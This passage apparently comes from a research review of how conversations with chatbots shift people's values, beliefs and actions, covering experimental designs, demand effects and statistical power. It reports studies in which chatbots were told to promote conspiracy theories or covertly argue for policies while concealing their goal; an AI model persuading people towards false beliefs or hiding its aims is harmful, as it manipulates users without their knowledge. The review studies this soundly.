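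In the study by Rahman and colleagues, conversations with chatbots mainly raised self-enhancement, which includes achievement. How much people value achievement is only weakly tied to their behaviour in ordinary life, so even a genuine rise might produce little visible change in what they do. If their behaviour did not change, that would be weak evidence that the rise was not genuine.

### Four possible outcomes

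An experiment that measures both stated and expressed values before and after a conversation has four possible outcomes, each with more than one explanation.

| | Expressed value changes | Expressed value stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value changes | Real change, or a passing influence on both | Compliance with the chatbot or the researcher, or a change that has had no occasion to show |
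| Stated value stays the same | Unnoticed uptake, pressure from an audience, or action on a value the person already held | No effect, or measures too noisy to detect one |

Compliance here means people give the answer that seems wanted without adopting it. Unnoticed uptake means they absorb something from the chatbot that shows in their writing or choices but not in how they see themselves.

Almost no experiments have measured both stated and expressed values. Most of the evidence concerns beliefs, attitudes or moral judgments, for which the same four outcomes are possible. This evidence shows how a change on one measure can fail to appear on another, but not how often this happens with values.

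The Hong Kong experiment, in which a chatbot argued against people's first ratings of immoral acts, seems to belong in the upper right cell. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and describe the chatbot's influence on those ratings as limited and inconsistent. But right after the conversations, the persuading chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on their index of persuasion by almost as much for punishment (0.10) as for immorality (0.11), but punishment ratings varied more from person to person. The results for the two measures clearly differed only after two weeks, when the gap between the chatbots had disappeared for punishment (*p* = 0.62) but not for immorality.

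Both ratings are stated values, since the researchers asked for them. The punishment rating is closer to a decision, though, and we might expect someone who had really come to see nepotism as more serious to want a harsher penalty. Teng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality and not of punishment. People may also consider an act very wrong and still oppose punishing it.

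### Changed beliefs and unchanged posts

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1 points.

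The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, added a measure of expression. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Five language models rated which side each post took. The table shows the results when the researchers told a chatbot to argue for the theory.

| Chatbot told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share of people who would post in favour (percentage points) |
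|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. The other three chatbots raised belief substantially, but none of the increases in posting was statistically significant (Claude and Grok came close, at *p* = 0.06). When the chatbots argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it, even though belief moved about equally far in both directions.

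Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. Someone who has moved from doubting a theory to leaning towards it may want to be surer before sharing it. The opposite change is less risky to express, since it only means keeping quiet or agreeing with the accepted account. If this explanation is right, the new belief is sincere, but people hold back from expressing it to an audience. It would be a mistake to classify this as compliance, although compliance would produce the same pattern in the table.

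Weighted sharing is an index that combines a post's position with how likely the person is to share it. Changes in this index correlated with changes in belief at 0.41 among people who heard arguments for a theory and 0.34 among those who heard arguments against it. Changes in belief therefore accounted for only about 17 and 12 per cent of the variation in sharing changes. The asymmetry in sharing also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Some of them apparently became more cautious in public without changing their minds, the outcome in the lower left cell of the table of outcomes.

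A lower rating can also overstate how much a belief has changed. *Just the Facts* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments of this kind, the statement people rated often included the evidence they had given for their theory. Someone who accepted that this evidence was wrong might lower their rating and still believe in the conspiracy for other reasons. The study therefore includes a version in which people rate a more abstract summary of their belief. Ratings of values have the same problem when a questionnaire item closely resembles the conversation. For example, a person may lower their rating after conceding a point about one promotion, even though they care about success as much as before.

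### Donations, petitions and what people already care about

Chatbots can also change what people do with their money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people talk with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. A control group discussed a non-political topic. Afterwards, all 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who had talked with the chatbot gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

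The money was real, unlike the virtual €10 in the experiment with Alex the fundraiser, but the amount was small and participants had just received it. The chatbot stressed how much good a donation does, so people who already cared about children may have learned a new way to act on that concern. The results would look the same if they had instead come to care more about children.

The later results support the first explanation. About four and a half months afterwards, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. People who had come to value helping others more should have been more generous the second time too. In the same project's experiments on political attitudes, a little of the persuasion did last. Among participants who returned after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage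 points to 1.9.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also compares attitudes with actions. It reports two experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

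The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, these estimates are very imprecise (rough 95 per cent intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79). The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. There could therefore still be a moderate correlation.

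Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes minds, from mobilization, which gets people to act on views they already hold. A supporter of nuclear disarmament who signs because a chatbot asked them to has expressed a value more strongly than before, but the value itself may not have changed. New behaviour after a conversation is therefore not enough to show that someone's values have changed, even when the behaviour is real and requires some sacrifice.

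### Saying what the room thinks

An audience can also lead people to express views they may not hold. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments in which people joined small group chats with AI agents playing their coworkers. The researchers randomly assigned each group to lean conservative or liberal. People in conservative groups expressed more conservative positions than people in liberal groups, even after adjusting for their own politics.

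In a chat with a few colleagues, people who disagree can't stay silent unnoticed as they could on a large public platform, and they have to keep working with the same people afterwards. The participants may therefore have changed what they said while keeping their private opinions. Some may instead have been persuaded by what the others wrote. A private questionnaire some time after the chat would help distinguish these explanations, because people who had only been polite should return to their earlier answers once the group was gone.

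Concern about an audience would thus have discouraged people from posting about a conspiracy theory they had come to find more believable, but encouraged people in a group chat to voice the majority's politics. Compliance can affect either expressed views or questionnaire answers, depending on who the person thinks will read them, so expressed views are not automatically more sincere.

Sometimes the expressed value isn't the writer's own. In *Whose Values?*, a study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, language models rewrote people's constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Readers found that the rewritten comments put less emphasis on conservation values and more on benevolence and universalism. A classifier would register a change in expressed values even if the original writers' values had stayed the same.

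### Borrowed language without a matching shift

Only one of the randomized experiments covered here, by Rahman and colleagues, paired a values questionnaire with an analysis of what people wrote. People who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal focus on the questionnaire, and the advice they wrote contained words and ideas from their conversation. This looks like the upper left cell, where both measures change. But people whose advice used more of the chatbot's language did not shift further on the questionnaire.

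If writing in the chatbot's words had caused the shift, the two should have been correlated. They were independent, which suggests that the conversation separately affected what people had available to write about and which values were on their minds. A real link could also have gone undetected for two more mundane reasons.

The measure of uptake leaves out whatever the chatbot told everyone. In a further analysis of meaning, the researchers removed content common to many conversations, and people's advice still resembled the rest of their own chatbot's messages more than the rest of the messages a stranger received. So people did absorb details particular to their own conversation. But the shift towards personal focus occurred in all three chatbot groups, and shared content that the measure of uptake missed may have caused it.

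The other reason is noise, which is worse for changes than for single scores. When two measurements are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is

(reliability − correlation between the two measurements) / (1 − correlation between the two measurements)

For illustration, take the average reliability of 0.76 and assume that people's scores in the first two rounds correlated at 0.65. The reliability of the change is then 0.11 / 0.35 = 0.31. If the measure of uptake had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between uptake and shift would appear as

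0.5 × √(0.31 × 0.5) = 0.20

A study of 150 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23 between its measures, so the experiment could easily have missed a fairly strong link.

The experiment also didn't measure expressed values in the strict sense, because borrowed words don't show which goals someone prioritises when giving advice. The 200 participants wrote 600 pieces of advice, and a rater like the one in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* could score each for the values behind its recommendation. The rater couldn't be told who had used a chatbot. Its scores might still be biased towards text that sounds like a chatbot's, so human readers would have to check a sample.

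None of the experiments described here has used both such scores and a values questionnaire after conversations with chatbots that promote different values. Tradition and stimulation would be good values for two such chatbots to promote. They lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, and Bardi and Schwartz found them the most closely tied to behaviour, so a real change in either should be easier to see in what people later do.

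## What self-report can miss and what it can invent

Even a well-designed values questionnaire can mislead, because a rating depends on more than how much someone cares about what they are rating. After discussing a friend's job offer with a chatbot, a person may rate success higher because they think the researcher wants them to, because they have just advised the friend to take the job, or because they now interpret "very much like me" slightly differently. They may also give the same rating as before even though the conversation changed their values.

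### Guessing what the researcher wants

A demand effect is a change in answers that happens because participants guess what the researcher expects. In chatbot studies, this is often easy to guess. After a chatbot had argued about defence spending, Wise and colleagues asked participants to "reassess" their earlier opinion on public spending. The researchers avoided mentioning persuasion to limit demand effects, but participants could still infer from the word "reassess" that a change was expected, and from the chatbot's arguments which direction it should take.

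de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated the size of such effects by causing them on purpose. In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people did 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. The researchers told some people that they expected participants to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these open statements, the undistorted answer should lie somewhere between the two groups' answers. The groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not significant. When the researchers instead told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, the average difference rose to 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

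The smaller figure, 0.13 standard deviations, is the better guide to chatbot studies, which rarely ask participants for favours. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved views on basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after the conversation, which made the aim obvious. Even if demand accounted for 0.13 of that shift, the remaining 0.23 would be nearly seven times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The shift in self-concept after personal conversations with GPT-4o was only *d* = 0.22, so a demand effect of 0.13 would be more than half of it.

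Demand effects may be smaller still in surveys. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random part of them the hypothesis. They then calculated

demand effect = (treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people not told)

On average, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. That was still true when the researchers offered people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, although the bonus had an effect in some of the experiments. Many participants evidently weren't paying enough attention to help confirm the hypothesis. Only 33 per cent of those not told the hypothesis could pick it from a list of six or seven, and in the first two experiments, telling people the hypothesis raised that share by just 14 to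 19 percentage points.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* comes closer to the subject of the chatbot studies. Its three experiments, with 2,254 participants in total, included a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about, but not their judgments or attitudes.

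In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024), the researchers gave two groups strong cues in opposite directions, as an ill-intentioned colleague might. The cues could not erase or reverse real effects, but in the larger online samples they could produce an effect where none existed. This is a warning for studies of neutral chatbots, where the true effect could be nil. A 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

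In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, supposedly on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no notice, a third saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

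If participants had been raising their ratings to be obliging, revealing the goal should have made the shift larger, but the shift halved. This is good though not conclusive evidence against simple compliance. The card told participants what a campaign wanted, and people have less reason to oblige a campaign than a researcher. Someone who reads a chatbot's secret instructions may also conclude that the researchers expect them to resist, in which case part of the drop is itself a demand effect.

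None of these tests used a values questionnaire. Most chatbot studies also question the same people before and after the conversation, and de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth note that this design is widely thought to strengthen demand effects. Researchers could check for these effects by telling a random third of each group that they expect the conversation to make people care more about success, and another third that they expect it to make people care less. If those two thirds give similar ratings, demand effects are not a serious problem.

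### Respectable answers and earlier answers

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find. It affects everyone who fills in a values questionnaire, so it does not by itself create a difference between groups, but it can if a conversation changes how respectable an answer seems or reminds people that someone may read what they write. The people who rated themselves less stingy and less jealous after talking with GPT-4o may have been presenting themselves better without seeing themselves differently.

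The shift in the study by Rahman and colleagues is harder to explain by a desire to look good. It consisted mainly of higher ratings for self-enhancement, which includes wealth and power, and most people would rather look caring than greedy. A desire to look good could produce that result only if the chatbot had made self-interest seem more acceptable, for instance by treating salary as a normal consideration.

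Assigning people to one of two chatbots that promote opposite values would help separate ordinary self-presentation from real influence. Self-presentation should push both groups' ratings in the same flattering direction, while real influence should push them apart. Anonymous answers may help too, but the evidence is mixed. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth cite experiments in which greater anonymity changed how generously people behaved and another in which it made little difference.

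People also want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just written "take the job" may rate ambition higher to match. In other designs, the same tendency can hide a change. A participant who rates a manager's nepotism at 8, talks for five minutes and sees the same scale again may repeat the 8 to avoid seeming inconsistent. Velez and colleagues asked one of their three questions about basic income every week during the experiment. If people settled into a habitual answer, the weekly surveys understated the covert chatbot's effect.

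Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of political framing in which the researchers asked a key question only in the last survey, so that nobody would feel pressed to keep their opinion consistent. Participants therefore had no earlier answer to remember or repeat out of habit. But the researchers also had no starting score, which makes effects much harder to detect. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by using different portraits in each round.

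Questions about values can themselves change the answers, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier research, and using different portraits doesn't solve this problem. Their participants also rated ten values on a short survey before the three rounds of portraits. Thinking about values so often may be one reason that even the control group drifted towards personal focus. Comparison with a control group removes this drift, but it can't show whether the chatbot affects only people whom the first questionnaire has already set thinking about values. To test for that, researchers can give the first questionnaire to a random half of each group. If the chatbot has the same effect on people who didn't receive the questionnaire, the questionnaire didn't change that effect.

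A conversation may also change what the rating scale means to a person. Suppose someone talks with a chatbot about an executive who works through every weekend. Their own ambition now looks modest by comparison, so they rate a portrait of an ambitious person as less like them than before, although they want success as much as ever. Centring the scores corrects for a general tendency to give higher or lower ratings, but not for a new standard on one value.

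Before and after the conversation, participants could rate how much an invented person cares about success, based on the same three-sentence description each time. If those ratings change, participants are using the scale differently, because the description is the same. Questions that ask people to choose between two goods are less prone to this problem because they involve no scale.

### Changes that people do not notice

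Asking people whether a chatbot has influenced them is the simplest way to study this, and probably the worst. Li and colleagues ended their survey by asking participants, yes or no, whether they had noticed a change in their self-concept. Of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, 13 (28 per cent) said yes. The researchers conclude that most people were unaware that their self-image had moved towards the chatbot's personality.

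However, people moved towards the chatbot by an average of less than two points on a 100-point slider, so most had very little to notice. It is also unclear whether the 13 had noticed anything real, since some people will answer yes to such a question after any conversation about their proudest achievement. The answers would be more informative if the researchers had compared them with the other topic group's answers and with how much each person's ratings had changed.

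Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one (*p* = 0.43) and liked the two about equally (*p* = 0.12), from which Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware of the persuasion. But rating how convincing a chatbot is doesn't measure awareness. A participant could see exactly what the persuading chatbot was doing and still think its arguments were good, and another could find a chatbot convincing about the merits of cats. With 53 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

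A direct question about the chatbot's purpose works better. After the conversation, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how strongly people recognized that someone had tried to persuade them. Those who had read the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had seen only the AI label. They also argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. Many of the others had evidently not fully grasped the chatbot's purpose, although at least 98 per cent of every group knew they were talking with an AI.

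Awareness made a large difference here, unlike in the experiments with partisan chatbots and biased writing assistants, where noticing the bias or receiving a warning did little. This may be because the card warned people in advance of both the position and the method, whereas someone who knows only that an assistant may be biased has to work these out.

A comparison of randomly assigned groups can detect an influence whether or not people notice it, because the comparison does not rely on people's explanations of their answers. So if people say they noticed nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing happened. It is also weak evidence of hidden manipulation, unless the ratings show a change.

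### Changes that the scores do not show

A broad questionnaire item may miss a narrow change. After the conversation, a person may give a partner's wishes more weight only when deciding where to live. An item describing someone who cares about the people close to them also covers birthdays, illnesses and money, so the person's rating may not change. A change this narrow would not count as a change of value, but it could still decide whether the person moves.

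Rating scales are also coarse. The covert argument for or against basic income moved the average by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. On a single question, that is equivalent to one person in twenty moving one step and everyone else staying put. A questionnaire can detect a shift that small only in a very large group, and a person whose view has moved by a tenth of a step will usually tick the same box. Researchers can include questions at several levels, from the decision under discussion to the general value, to see how far a change extends.

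Opposite movements can cancel out in an average. In the open conversations about basic income, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations towards opposition and opponents moved 0.22 towards support. If the sample had been split evenly between the two groups, average support would have changed by only (0.22 − 0.42) / 2 = −0.10 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues avoided this cancellation by counting movement towards the chatbot's assigned side as positive for everyone.

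A neutral chatbot has no assigned side to define which changes in people's values count as positive. Suppose that talking with one makes half the participants value achievement more, by 0.4 standard deviations, and the other half less, by the same amount. The average change is zero, and the effect shows up only as more variation in individual changes than in the control group. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the variance of the changes rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.4² = 0.76. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 560 people per group. The effect would be far easier to detect if researchers predicted beforehand who would move which way. For example, if the conversation is about a job offer, they could separate people who already lean towards taking it from those who lean against it.

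### What fifty people per group can show

Sample size limits all of these comparisons. By convention, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, a probability called its power. When two equal groups answer a questionnaire once, the smallest effect with that chance of reaching significance is about

2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent. The square root gives the typical chance difference between the two averages.

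Measuring everyone beforehand helps, because researchers can then compare changes, which removes lasting differences between people. If the correlation between the two scores is *r*, the formula gains another factor, √(2 × (1 − *r*)). For 50 people per group and a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2/50) × √(2 × 0.3) = 0.43

| People per group | One questionnaire, after the chat | Before and after, correlation 0.7 |
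|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 13,600 | 0.034 | 0.026 |

With 50 people per group, Rahman and colleagues found shifts towards personal focus of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which are about as small as the study could reliably detect. They also report the smallest detectable effect next to each null result, a practice worth copying.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. If a chatbot's true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. The estimate would have to reach about 0.30 to be significant, so every significant result in the expected direction would be at least one and a half times the true effect. This is a reason to expect smaller effects when researchers repeat the early chatbot experiments with more people.

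The other experiments had similar limits. Lyu and colleagues calculate that their two-week study could detect a difference of 0.45 between its two chatbots. Teng and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects they describe as large, and Li and colleagues planned theirs for the medium-to-large effects found in earlier research. Studies planned this way can confirm that a chatbot has a big influence but could miss a smaller one, so finding no effect doesn't show that there is none.

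The last row of the table shows what it would take to detect the covert effect on views of basic income, 0.034, with one questionnaire. Velez and colleagues had about 1,150 people in the covert group and 1,410 in the comparison groups. With a single questionnaire, groups of that size would give a standard error of about 0.040, which is larger than the effect. The published standard error is 0.018, about what a single questionnaire would give with nearly five times as many people. Even so, an effect had to be about 0.05 (2.8 × 0.018) to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, so the estimate of 0.034 is best read as very small and possibly zero.

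### Whether two weeks proves internalization

Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both write about internalization. Lyu and colleagues infer it from the fact that the changed judgments lasted two weeks, since mere compliance should end once the pressure to comply does.

This assumes that the pressure was gone, but the participants had come back to the same study, run by the same researchers. Anyone who answered to please them the first time had the same reason to do so again.

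Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory, but the follow-up reused dilemmas that people had already discussed and judged. Suppose the chatbot changed four of someone's 20 verdicts, and two weeks later the person remembered and repeated three of those answers. Three quarters of the shift would remain, about as much as in the study, even if the person's approach to new dilemmas had not changed.

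Of the 160 people Lyu and colleagues recruited, 34 did not complete all three sittings. If those who disliked arguing with a chatbot were less likely to return, the people who remained would look more persuaded than the full group would have.

Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than human influence because a chatbot can tailor its arguments so precisely. They cite research in which people's conformity to others faded within about three days, but that research did not use their scenarios or conversations. Comparing the two kinds of influence would require people to discuss the same scenarios for the same time with either a chatbot or a person making the same case. The larger persuasion experiments give little reason to expect AI's influence to last unusually long, since their effects mostly shrank over weeks or months.

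The researchers could measure how much of the effect is memory by randomly choosing ten of the 20 dilemmas for each participant to discuss with the chatbot and holding back the other ten until the follow-up. The two chatbots' groups would differ only on the discussed dilemmas if people had just remembered their verdicts, but about equally on both sets if they had adopted a principle. A difference of 0.5 on the discussed dilemmas and 0.2 on the new ones would suggest that about two fifths of the influence had generalized.

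Even an effect on new dilemmas could reflect participants' wish to please the researchers. Asking the questions in a seemingly unrelated survey, such as one about shopping habits, would remove most of that wish along with the cues to memory. This requires some deception, which Mummolo and Peterson point out may be unnecessary where demand effects are as small as those they found. Deception may still be justified when testing a claim as strong as a lasting change in someone's values, provided the researchers explain it afterwards.

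### Remedies and their price

No single control group deals with all of these problems, and each additional group requires more people. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with before-and-after scores that correlate at 0.7, a study needs about 235 people per group. A study with five groups would therefore need almost 1,200 people: two groups that talk to chatbots arguing opposite sides, one that talks to a neutral chatbot, one that writes about the dilemma for the same length of time, and one that only answers the questionnaires.

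Asking people to give up money or time discourages them from giving answers they don't mean, but only if the sacrifice is large enough. In an effort task with real pay, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20 per cent rise in their pay.

| Threat | Sign in a chatbot study | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | Answers depend on which hypothesis people have heard | Tell random subgroups opposite hypotheses; repeat the questions later under another pretext |
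| Social desirability | Opposed chatbots both move ratings in the flattering direction | Opposed personas; anonymous answers; costly choices |
| Consistency with a recent answer | Ratings shift only when people write their advice first | Vary the order at random |
| Remembered items | The effect persists on old items but not on new ones | New items at follow-up |
| Being asked about values | Scores drift without any conversation | A no-chat control group; a random half skips the first questionnaire |
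| Shifted understanding of the scale | Ratings of an unchanged description also move | Fixed descriptions; choices between two goods |
| Extra time spent thinking | People who write alone for as long shift just as far | A time-matched writing task |
| Unnoticed influence | Ratings move, but people report no change | Compare randomly assigned groups; ask what the chatbot was trying to do |
| Items too broad | Views of one decision move, but general ratings do not | Items at several levels, from the decision to the value |
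| Opposite movements | The average stays flat while individual changes vary more | Count movement towards the chatbot's side; predict subgroups in advance |
| Small sample | Wide intervals, and large effects that shrink on repetition | More people; a measurement beforehand; the smallest detectable effect beside each null result |
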